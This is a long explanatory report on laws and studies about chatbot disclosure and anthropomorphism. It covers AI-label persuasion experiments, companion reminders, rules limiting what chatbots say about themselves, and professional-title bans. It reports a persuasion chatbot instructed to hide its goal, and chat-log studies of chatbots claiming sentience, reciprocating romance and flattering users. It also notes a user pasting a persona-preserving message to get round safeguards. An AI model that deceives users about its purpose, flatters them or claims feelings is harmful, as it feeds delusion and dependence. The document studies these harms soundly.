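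The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions, which were the same in every conversation, were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal. It had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments to the disclosure.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

- 509 people saw no disclosure at all.
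- 494 people saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content, which stated that they would be talking to "an AI chatbot, not a person". They had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat.
- 497 people saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. It stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to conceal its goal. The banner also mentioned the instruction to change their opinion.

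Without a disclosure, people moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. They moved 13.1 points with the identity notice and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure.

Failing to find a difference between the first two figures would not mean much by itself, because small experiments often miss real effects. So the researchers used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out any effect larger than a limit chosen in advance. They set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, a small effect by the usual standards. After adjusting for people's initial views and for the policy, they estimated that the notice changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2. The whole interval lies inside the limit, so by this test the notice made practically no difference. Even at the end of the interval most favourable to the notice, it would have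 removed only about a sixth of the chatbot's influence.

The notice also had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. The warmth result bears on anthropomorphism more directly than the persuasion result does, because people might feel colder towards a chatbot if learning that it is an AI made it seem less like a person. The estimated change in warmth was a rise of 1.35 points out of 100, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

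Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, so bad design doesn't explain the result. The researchers' explanation is that the label told people nothing new, since 98% of those without one also knew the chatbot was not human. In that group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label.

The experiment is a limited test of the law. The researchers chose mostly policies on which an earlier study had found chatbots persuasive, so the shifts of 12 or 13 points are larger than one should expect on the average issue. They also studied only political persuasion in a single short chat. A notice might still affect whether someone follows a chatbot's medical advice or grows attached to it over several months.

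### Why disclosing intent worked

The intent disclosure cut persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the identity notice alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies, but these are not 60 independent confirmations, because the method partly pulls each policy's estimate towards the average. About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure did not correctly recall it. Assuming that it affected only those who did, the researchers estimate that it reduced persuasion among them by about 8.6 points.

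Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the result with the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer research. It holds that people become more critical of what they hear when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, and how. A label that only names the source does not make them recognise this.

Several measurements fit this account. People who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that the chatbot had tried to persuade them. They reported arguing back in their heads more, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed in their messages, compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found the conversation more manipulative and felt five points colder towards the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they had not simply given up on the conversation.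 The researchers measured most of these reactions after people gave their final opinions, so this doesn't establish that the reactions caused the smaller shift.

The explanation that people learned something new is only partly satisfying, because everyone had read that the conversation was campaign outreach. The group without a disclosure averaged about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness of being persuaded, which is above the midpoint, so many people already suspected that they were being persuaded. The intent disclosure may have worked by turning a vague suspicion into a certainty, or because people dislike learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its purpose. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the intent disclosure saw the position, the method and the instruction to conceal together.

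A law requiring such disclosures might have a smaller effect than the study found, because an honest campaign would not tell its chatbot to hide its goal and so would have nothing as damning to disclose. Dishonest campaigns might write misleading disclosures, which is why the researchers want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit. The effect may also wear off as people get used to such messages. Some of it may come from pride, since people who have just read that a chatbot is trying to change their minds may not want to admit that it succeeded.

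The disclosure also has a drawback, because it makes a chatbot less persuasive whether its claims are true or false. It would therefore hinder a health agency that uses a chatbot to answer worries about a vaccine. In the experiment, the disclosure made people think worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and support stronger penalties for organisations that use such methods.

The laws described above do not require operators to disclose what they have instructed a chatbot to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest using the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model. Under that regulation, political advertisements must be labelled as such and include the sponsor's name and an explanation of the main criteria behind any targeting that uses personal data.

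An intent disclosure would be harder to write for a companion chatbot than for a persuasive one. A persuasive chatbot's instructions state a definite goal, so the disclosure can quote them. A companion chatbot may keep people talking because of its training, the app's notifications or the way the company charges, and its instructions may not mention this. A law could require a plain statement of the commercial interest, such as "this company earns more when you use the app for longer". Nobody knows whether that would change anything, but it would tell many users something they had not thought about.

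### When people really don't know

The British experiment could not show what a notice does for someone who mistakes a chatbot for a human, because almost none of the participants did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite two other studies that help answer this question. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) studied written messages instead of conversations and reported their result in the title, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations in which a language model argued against conspiracy theories reduced people's belief in the theories even when people thought they were talking to a human.

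The conspiracy study is the more informative of the two for this question. In that study, persuasion was similar whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. An identity notice would therefore probably not have reduced persuasion much, even for people who didn't know they were talking to an AI. This makes some sense, because an argument that relies on facts does not need a human behind it. The British result alone leaves open the possibility that a notice protects people who are fooled, but that too few were fooled for this to matter.

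Emotional support seems to be different. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, tested separately how a supportive reply's actual source and its believed source affected people. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. People may feel heard partly because they think somebody has listened, whereas a fact is equally true whoever supplies it.

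Whether a label that reduces this feeling does good depends on the situation. A lonely person who gets a kind message and then learns that software wrote it loses some comfort, but a legislator who wants to prevent emotional dependence might count that loss as success. The effect comes from learning that software wrote the message, so the study offers little evidence about people who chose a companion app because it was an AI.

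### Reminders for people who are already attached

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that reminders could harm exactly those people. The paper reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, and Campos-Castillo explains it in an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*.

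People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human, and form strong attachments anyway. A reminder is therefore unlikely to prevent attachment, and might even strengthen it. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect software not to judge them, tease them or spread their secrets, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Reminding users that they are talking to software could therefore encourage them to confide more.

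The researchers also worry that a reminder might bring out the sadness some isolated users already feel because their companion isn't a person. In the most extreme case, Campos-Castillo fears, telling a vulnerable person that their companion is out of reach in this reality could encourage them to think of suicide as a way to join it. She points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

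The claim that reminders won't prevent attachment is well supported, since many people become attached to chatbots they know to be software. The claims of harm are more speculative and hard to reconcile with it. If a reminder does nothing because users already know the fact, it should not make them confide more either. Both claims can hold only if a reminder brings the fact back to mind after the user has stopped thinking about it, which is also how Bores expects reminders to weaken attachment. The argument gives good reason to think that reminders could help or harm, but little reason to expect one over the other.

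The fear about suicide should be taken seriously, but we can't tell from a final message what effect a reminder would have had. New York's law also requires AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, so a reminder would not be the only safeguard.

Campos-Castillo and Laestadius would keep reminders, but they want research on how to word them, when to send them and when to hold them back, for instance during an emotionally intense conversation. New York's law already allows some flexibility in timing. It sets a maximum interval of three hours, so an operator could send a reminder early, during a calmer stretch, to avoid interrupting a crisis, but couldn't postpone one past the limit.

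In the interview, Campos-Castillo says New York's reminder includes the statement that the companion is unable to feel human emotion. That statement was in the earlier bill but is not in the law. The worry about distress seems stronger for it than for the wording New York adopted, because someone who already knows that a companion isn't human may still hope that it cares, and the dropped statement would have contradicted that hope every three hours. But it was also the only part of the notice that could have corrected a false belief about the companion's feelings, so the wording most likely to change what attached users believe may also be the most likely to hurt them.

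Nobody seems to have published a trial of reminders on a companion app since the paper appeared. A useful trial would compare at least three versions of the app: one with no interruptions, one that periodically suggests a break, and one that states at the same intervals that the companion is not human. If the last two worked equally well, the benefit would come from the interruption, and the law would not need to require the statement that the chatbot is not human. Studying California's reminder for minors would not answer this question, because it combines that statement with a suggestion to take a break.

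The nine state laws that start in 2027 might provide a rougher test, since researchers could compare users in states with and without reminders. That will work only if companies show the notices solely where the law requires them, and many may find it simpler to show them everywhere. A three-hour interval would also give researchers few reminders to study, since average daily use in the MIT and OpenAI trial was far below three hours. Only the heaviest users will see these reminders, and they may be the people whom the reminders could help or hurt most.

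### Where a notice carries news

People are much more likely to mistake an AI for a person when the AI contacts them or answers where they expect a human. Someone who picks up the telephone, replies to a stranger on social media or negotiates with a seller by email has not chosen to talk to a machine, and the voice or writing may not reveal that they are doing so.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI that speaks on the telephone should state at the start of the call that it is an AI, and a distinctive tone alone is not enough. AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table or negotiating a contract, must identify themselves to the people they deal with and disclose whom they are acting for. If the provider can't predict whether an agent will meet a human, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever the agent is reasonably likely to meet one.

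The duty to name whoever is behind the agent is the closest thing in the guidelines to an intent disclosure. Someone who learns that a friendly caller is an AI knows what the caller is, but if they also learn that it is calling for a debt collector, they can guess the purpose of the call.

The guidelines leave one sizeable gap. If a customer-service employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it properly and sends it, the customer doesn't have to be told. This exemption doesn't apply when an employee could in theory step in but doesn't, though an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference.

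The American companion laws mostly miss the situations in which people are likely to be mistaken. New York and California both exempt bots that companies use only for customer service, where a customer might well think an employee is replying. The laws instead cover companion apps, whose users nearly always know they are talking to software. California's test of whether a reasonable person would be misled is a sensible way to direct notices to those who need them, but the law applies it to a type of product that will mislead few adults.

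When people learn from a notice that they are talking to a chatbot, the more likely benefit is that they can decide whether to have the conversation at all. They might hang up, ask for a human or speak more freely because no person is listening. The conspiracy study suggests that the notice may not make them harder to persuade. The British experiment could not measure the benefit of having that choice, because participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before moving on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the experiment also can't show whether labels help people who come across AI-generated posts in a social-media feed.

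Fraudsters will ignore these rules and might conceivably benefit from them. If honest companies' systems always say they are not human, people may start to assume that a caller who doesn't say so is human. Nobody appears to have tested this. The effect would matter most on the telephone, where a listener who hears a convincing voice has little else to go on.

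## Rules on how a chatbot may speak about itself

An identity notice does little good if, a few messages later, the chatbot answers "are you a real person?" with "of course I am". Some legislatures have therefore also limited what chatbots may claim about themselves. These limits can also address the belief that a companion chatbot has feelings, which identity notices mostly don't. Messages like "I missed you" can persuade people of this even when they know the chatbot is software.

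### Washington, New York and China

Washington's HB 2225 has the narrowest limit. According to the law firm Hunton (2026), the governor signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), operators must take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from "claiming to be human, including when asked". They must also prevent any output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. "Of course I'm a real person" would break this rule. "I'm an AI, and I love you" probably wouldn't, because it doesn't contradict the notice. For adults, the law therefore addresses the risk that users mistake a chatbot for a human, but not the risk that they attribute a mind to it.

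For minors, HB 2225 also bans "manipulative engagement techniques". This part is mostly a design rule, requiring operators to take reasonable measures against romantic bonds, excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going. One item also regulates what the chatbot says about itself. It restricts simulated loneliness, guilt or distress because of their effect on a user who wants to leave, cut down or delete the account, and it applies only when that wish prompts them.

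New York's S9051B restricts far more, though only for minors. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, according to Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, and it takes effect on the same day as Washington's law. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve features that an operator may offer only after establishing that the user is an adult. Four of them limit self-description:

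- output suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"
- output stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure, which overlaps with bans on professional titles
- output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals"
- anything that deceives minors about its "mechanical and non-sentient nature"

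These clauses, taken literally, cover much harmless output. A history app that answers a fourteen-year-old's questions as Napoleon suggests that it is a human character, though the child knows it isn't. The clause on opinions applies even when the user asks for one, so a chatbot may have to be careful about saying which of two poems is better. Operators face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which gives them a reason to read the clauses broadly.

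Other items on the New York list are design rules that restrict flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and the use of health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours before. A chatbot could break the last of these without mentioning the information, for example by using what a child confided on Monday to choose a topic on Tuesday. Popular AI points out that the law doesn't define flattery, and that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety.

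The law also applies beyond companion apps to any generative AI system that holds a continuing, adaptive conversation. It exempts businesses' internal tools and narrow tools that can't answer questions outside their purpose. A general-purpose assistant is therefore covered even if its maker sells it for office work.

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, rely much less on wording. They apply to services that simulate a human personality and provide continuing emotional interaction, but not to customer service, work assistants and similar tools. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Providers must make users aware that they are dealing with an AI service, not a person, and must show a prominent reminder to anyone who seems excessively dependent. City-Yuwa's translation of the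 full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), also includes a requirement to remind users of the time they have spent after every two hours of continuous use. The translated text does not specifically bar a chatbot from claiming to have feelings.

The rest of the Chinese rules on attachment concern design. Providers must not "excessively cater to users" or "induce emotional dependency or addiction", in the English wording of Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service, or keep a conversation going to obstruct a user who asks to leave. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

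| Law | Limit on wording | Where it becomes a design rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, HB 2225 | No "claiming to be human", and nothing that conflicts with the identity notice | For minors, no romantic bonds, attachment-building praise or guilt at leaving |
| New York, S9051B (minors only) | No suggestion that the chatbot is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions"; no "personal opinions" | No flattery, unprompted emotional questions or reuse of older personal information |
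| China, Interim Measures | Users must know that they are dealing with an AI | No inducing dependence, no obstructing exit, no virtual partners or relatives for minors |

The Chinese rules had a large effect almost immediately. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that the country's two biggest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, closed their user-built personas around the day the Measures came into force. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, though only some of them had built a persona. The companies kept their general assistants running. The Measures don't define continuing emotional interaction precisely, and removing the characters made purely for company was the easiest way to avoid it.

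Users who had modelled personas on dead relatives or partners mourned the loss of those personas, while some parents were relieved. Some companion use moved to other apps. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, directed users to its separate companion app, Maoxiang, and smaller apps kept running. Within weeks, the design rule changed what millions of people could use, which no wording rule has done for chatbots. It also caused the kind of loss that Replika's users described when their companions changed.

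### Taking out "I"

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 1993 that computers should not call themselves "I", and that people should not describe them with verbs such as "know", "think" and "understand". Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) suggested replacing "I" with "language models", and having the system mention who created it and what data it learned from. Glaese and colleagues (2022) wrote rules that barred a chatbot from claiming feelings, opinions or religious beliefs, or pretending to have a body or a life history.

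If someone writes that their partner has left them, a typical chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry, that sounds really painful. Do you want to talk about it?" Under the strictest of these proposals, its reply would be closer to "Separation often causes grief. Common ways of coping include the following." The second reply makes no claim about an inner life, but it is colder, and in the loneliness experiments the friendliest chatbot helped people most.

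New York may have come close to making one of these proposals law. When the sponsor introduced the bill, the New York State Senate published a summary that listed output suggesting the chatbot has "personal opinions, pronouns, and experiences human emotions". It isn't clear whether "pronouns" meant "I" or words such as "she", and the version that passed both houses doesn't mention pronouns.

Few studies have tested whether such changes work. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 papers and sorted their remedies into nine types, including removing pronouns, disclosing that the system isn't human, using mechanical vocabulary and denying human abilities. Eleven of the papers proposed changes to a system's output. Only five of those tested whether the changes made the system seem less human-like, which would not by itself show that they reduce harm. Four papers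 specified exactly what text to change.

The researchers then gave 350 Americans 700 prompts with language models' replies, and asked them to mark whatever seemed human-like in the replies and rewrite it. The prompts and replies came from public datasets, only some of which record real conversations. Two people judged each reply, and in about 80% of cases at least one of them found something human-like. That figure is probably too high, since the task asked people to look for such things and a reply counted even if only one of its two judges marked something. But the variety of what they marked is a problem for anyone drafting a rule. At least one person saw feelings or opinions in 46% of the replies, social skills in 42%, the ability to think in 40%, a sense of self in 38% and physical action in 18%.

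Much of what seemed human to participants had nothing to do with the word "I". Some thought a long reply seemed human because it appeared to weigh many sides of a question. Others reacted to a discussion of spirituality, or to the phrase "Confidence: 100%", which suggested that the system could judge its own chance of being right. A single phrase can also give several impressions. "I'm sorry" implies an emotion, sympathy for the user and a self that is sorry, and removing all such hints from "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" takes three separate edits. A law banning the pronoun would leave most of these cues in place, and a law banning all of them would have to regulate length, subject matter and expressions of doubt.

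### Names, pronouns and tone

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested the effects of voice and the pronoun "I" separately. In the experiment, 2,165 American adults used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and replied either in text alone or in text with a voice. Adding the voice made people see the system as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate. Saying "I" raised ratings of accuracy and lowered ratings of risk in only one of the contexts tested. A ban on "I" might therefore help only in some contexts.

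In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) built a chatbot that gave investment advice and randomly assigned 1,256 people, mostly in the United States, to one of eight versions. The chatbot was called either "David" or a bot number, had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote either with friendly small talk or in a distant, procedural style. The eight versions covered every combination of these cues, so the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately.

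Participants rated how human-like the advisor was on a seven-point scale. The friendly style raised the rating by 0.29 points and the photograph by 0.20, though the photograph's effect was of borderline statistical significance. The human name had almost no effect (0.007 points). The version with all three human cues scored 0.57 points higher than the version with none. Perceived human-likeness also rose modestly in the ten-country experiment, which changed name, emoji and style together.

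None of the cues significantly changed how much people trusted the advisor. They may still have had a small effect, because people who saw the advisor as more human-like did trust it more. If that relationship were entirely causal, a rise of 0.29 points in perceived human-likeness would add only about 0.06 points of trust in the advisor's competence and about 0.12 points of emotional trust, which are both too small for an experiment of this size to detect reliably. The true relationship is probably weaker, since the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, and someone inclined to give high marks will give them to everything. Rewriting the chatbot's style therefore could not have changed trust much in this setting.

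People who know little about the subject are the most likely to benefit from such rules. Participants with little financial knowledge who saw the advisor as more human-like tended to trust its competence more, and that trust was linked to a lower sense of risk. The link was weaker for people who knew more. But the investment was imaginary and the conversation was scripted, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have lost money.

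These findings are awkward for wording rules, because a human name is the easiest cue to ban but mattered least. Tone mattered most, but it is much harder to define in a statute, and in this experiment it included pauses with "thinking" dots as well as words. A rule requiring a procedural tone would be a design rule, because it would govern how the whole product behaves.

### Claims to be conscious

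A rule against chatbots claiming to be conscious would be narrower than a rule on tone. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Microsoft's AI division, made the best-known case against such claims in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He was worried about "seemingly conscious AI", a system that shows all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not it is conscious. He thought developers could build one within two or three years by combining existing abilities, such as fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, apparent goals and claims about its own experience.

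Suleyman saw no evidence that current systems are conscious, but he feared that many people would believe they are, grow attached to them and eventually campaign for AI rights, welfare and even citizenship. He wanted companies to stop encouraging this belief. He also wanted them to build systems that present themselves only as AI and don't claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer or to want a life of their own. He suggested including moments that break the illusion.

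Much of Suleyman's argument is about design. A system with a long memory and apparent goals would seem conscious even if it never said it was. His argument also depends on the campaign for AI rights being a mistake. If there were a serious chance that a system could suffer, removing the outward signs would stop people from asking whether it could, without helping to answer the question. His case for limiting what chatbots claim is stronger if it rests on the harm to users, for which there is now some direct evidence.

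Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. An AI model labelled the 391,562 messages using 28 categories that the researchers had developed, and marked 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying sentience. Such messages appeared in every log but one. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient.

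The claims often came in response to something the user had written. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would claim or imply sentience within the next three messages were 3.9 times the usual odds. If the usual chance were 30%, for example, it would rise to about 63%. The odds that the chatbot would express romantic interest in return were 7.4 times the usual odds. Conversations also tended to go on considerably longer after the chatbot claimed sentience or either side expressed romantic interest.

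The chatbot most likely matched the user's feelings and so confirmed them. One user began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not misrepresent their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in the user.

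The logs can't show how much such a rule would help, because everyone in the sample had already been harmed and there are no unharmed users who heard the same claims to compare them with. The percentages are also approximate, since the AI model's labels agreed with the human majority 78% of the time. If the romantic message usually came first, the user was already attached, and banning the chatbot's reply would remove a confirmation of the belief but perhaps not its source. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise, appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, much more often than claims of sentience. The case for banning sentience claims is that they add to a process already under way, when the user is especially ready to believe them.

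Washington's law for adults would not cover most of these claims, because a chatbot can call itself a conscious AI without claiming to be human. New York's would cover them, but only for minors, and the four participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55.

Such a ban may be hardest to enforce in long conversations, where it matters most. Claims of sentience were more common in these conversations, and Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on. Automated tests that use only a few short exchanges could therefore miss these claims.

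### An open question about consciousness

A law that makes a chatbot deny having feelings requires it to answer a question that nobody has settled. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness and so no agreed way to test a machine for it. Even someone who thinks it very unlikely that today's chatbots feel anything could object to a compulsory denial, because a statute written in 2026 may still apply to systems built much later. A compulsory denial would also make a chatbot's statements about itself useless as evidence. They are already poor evidence, since chatbots learn to talk about feelings from human writing and companies then train them further on how to answer.

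None of the three laws requires a chatbot to volunteer that it has no feelings. New York's earlier bill would have required a notice that the companion was unable to feel human emotion. The enacted S9051B comes closest, because it treats the chatbot's "non-sentient nature" as a fact about which minors must not be deceived. Its definition of deception covers output with a "capacity or tendency to deceive" even "credulous and unthinking minors". If a fifteen-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is conscious and it answers that nobody knows for certain, many philosophers would call that answer honest, but a cautious company might worry that it breaks the law.

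A legislature can avoid this problem by requiring silence. A ban on claiming feelings doesn't oblige the chatbot to deny them, and Washington's notice that the chatbot is "not human" is true whether or not the chatbot is conscious. But silence doesn't correct anyone's beliefs, and some users may take a refusal to answer as a sign that the company is gagging the chatbot. One participant in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, and pasted it into one conversation after another. Such a user might also see a compulsory denial as gagging.

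The law could instead require a chatbot to say that the matter is uncertain, for example "There is no good evidence that this system has feelings, and experts disagree about how anyone could find out." This would be more accurate than a flat denial, and it would still give users a reason for doubt. But an attached user might take it to mean only that the companion could have feelings after all. The choice between requiring a denial, a refusal to answer or an expression of uncertainty depends heavily on how attached users react to each, and nobody seems to have tested this.

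Many of the most moving claims chatbots make about themselves are false on any theory of consciousness. A chatbot that did no processing between two conversations did not lie awake thinking about the user, and it had no childhood. Glaese and colleagues' rules against pretending to have a body or a life history cover some of these claims. A law limited to invented memories, experiences and activities would cover many of the statements that make people feel guilty about leaving a companion chatbot, without having to mention sentience.

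Training models to deny consciousness may also change what they say about other things. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, studied three small models made by Meta and Google. The models had been through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and often not to claim a mind. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models rated the minds of animals at 4.0 on average, while a sample of 500 people rated them at 6.3. When the researchers disabled the part of the models' internal representation that produces refusals, the rating for animals rose to 5.6, and the models expressed somewhat more belief in God and the supernatural. Directly adjusting the models to assert their own consciousness produced larger changes in the same directions.

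If this holds for larger models, a chatbot trained to deny its own mind might also understate the minds of animals when someone asks about the treatment of pigs, for example. But the evidence is indirect, because disabling refusals undoes much more than training about consciousness, and the researchers did not compare models that differed only in whether they were trained to make the denials. The changes also didn't make the models more like people in every respect. With refusals disabled, the models rated the minds of technological devices at 3.7, about twice the rating that people gave, and the models adjusted to assert consciousness rated them at 6.8.

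A law can't easily dictate how a company complies. A company could train the model not to make the claims, or use a separate program to block them before they reach the user. Blocking would probably avoid the side effects on answers about animals or religion. But the program would have to recognise claims of feeling however they were worded, and "I'll be here, counting the hours" contains no word for an emotion.

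## Rules on product names, professional titles and advertising

People often form an idea of a chatbot before they use it, from its name, its advertising or the job its maker says it can do. Several US states now forbid companies to imply that a chatbot is a licensed professional. Older consumer law forbids deceptive advertising of any product, and regulators can sometimes use such laws to make a company drop a name. Most of these rules concern what a system can do, so they are more relevant to role attribution and overtrust than to the belief that a machine has feelings.

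### Professional titles

California began restricting who may use medical titles in 1980. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) notes that these restrictions explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, which left some doubt about who was responsible when software independently used a title.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), which the governor signed that October, makes clear that existing restrictions on health professionals' titles can be enforced against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a restricted term in its "advertising or functionality". "Functionality" covers the chatbot's own messages, so a company would break the law if it advertised its bot as a licensed psychologist or if the bot introduced itself as one during a conversation. Each use is a separate violation, so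 forty chatbot messages signed "Dr Lee, MD" could count as forty violations. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can ask a court to stop the conduct.

The law also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. It is less clear whether a product openly called an "AI doctor" breaks the law, because its maker could argue that nobody thinks software holds a medical licence. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) leaves less room for that argument. It bars providers from stating or implying that their system is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor, from using any similar term for a provider of mental health care, and from implying that the system is capable of professional mental health care.

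| State | What companies may not claim | Limits on the service itself | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | That the system holds a health-care licence, or that a licensed human gives its advice | None | Licensing boards; each use is a separate violation |
| Nevada | That the system is a therapist or similar, or can provide professional mental health care | No systems specifically programmed to give such care | Up to $15,000 per violation |
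| Illinois | That they offer therapy, unless a licensed professional conducts it | No therapy by AI | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Tennessee | That the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | None | Private lawsuits |
| Colorado | That output comes from, has the endorsement of, or is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals | None in this provision | $1,000 per violation in an earlier version of the bill |

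Tennessee's law is less than a page long, according to LexBlog (2026), and took effect in July 2026. Its most unusual feature is that private parties can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws that deal only with mental-health bots, and several of the companion-chatbot laws include a similar ban on claiming to be a professional.

Colorado's law covers the most professions, including dietitians and attorneys. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox and Shah, 2026, *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*). The bill may have been narrowed before it passed. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of an earlier version, operators could not be "indicating or implying" that output was equivalent to a professional's services. The summary of the final act, the Colorado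 General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, uses only the word "stating". If courts read the act that narrowly, a legal chatbot called "Counsel" with a picture of a courtroom might comply, as long as its operator did not explicitly claim that its output was equivalent to a lawyer's services.

Laws like Tennessee's regulate wording, so a company can comply by changing how it describes its product. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* goes much further, forbidding companies to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. It also bars licensed therapists from letting an AI system talk to their clients in a therapeutic way and from using one to detect emotions. Colorado's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026) is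 less strict with therapists, allowing an AI system to take part in therapy only while the therapist is interacting with the client in real time.

The Illinois and Nevada laws still depend partly on words, because both exempt self-help material that does not "purport" to offer professional care. A company might therefore relabel the same conversations as "self-help" or "wellness coaching". This might not work, because Illinois defines therapy by its purpose, including any service meant to improve someone's mental health, and a court might not accept that a chatbot counts as "material". But a small company may well think it worth trying.

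A title ban also has no effect when someone describes their panic attacks to a general-purpose assistant, because the assistant has no therapist's title to remove. Nevada's ban on AI therapy would probably not help either, since the assistant was not programmed specifically for therapy. ELIZA's users credited it with insight because it turned their own sentences into a therapist's questions, and a modern chatbot can do that much better under any name. A title ban seems most likely to help people choosing a product who would otherwise pick an AI "therapist" over a human one, or over a chatbot that promises less.

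### The robot lawyer

Deception law can apply to product descriptions without a list of forbidden words. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an automated legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against the company. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and that it had not hired lawyers to check the quality of the legal features.

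DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. It had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case summary, DoNotPay may not claim that its service can substitute for any professional service unless it has evidence.

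DoNotPay's slogan already made clear that its "robot lawyer" was not a person, so an identity notice would only have repeated that. The slogan was misleading because the word "lawyer" implied a lawyer's competence.

The order allows DoNotPay to make the claim if it becomes true and the company can prove it. Nevada's law has no such exception. A provider whose chatbot had matched human therapists in a large trial would still break the law by advertising that the chatbot could provide professional mental health care. Whether the US constitution permits a state to ban such a true claim is a separate question. A test based on evidence will probably prevent false beliefs better over time, because AI systems keep improving and the statute does not change with them.

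Still, there are two reasons to prefer the title ban. It is easier to enforce, because it requires only reading an advertisement, whereas the evidence test requires judging the quality of the company's evidence. A professional title also implies more than skill. Doctors owe patients confidentiality and can lose their licence for negligence, so a chatbot called a "doctor" would mislead users who assumed the title included those protections, even if its diagnoses were excellent.

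The FTC's approach is also slow, and its order binds only one company. The order came after the sales, so someone who subscribed in 2021 would have waited about three years or more to receive the notice.

### The campaign against human words

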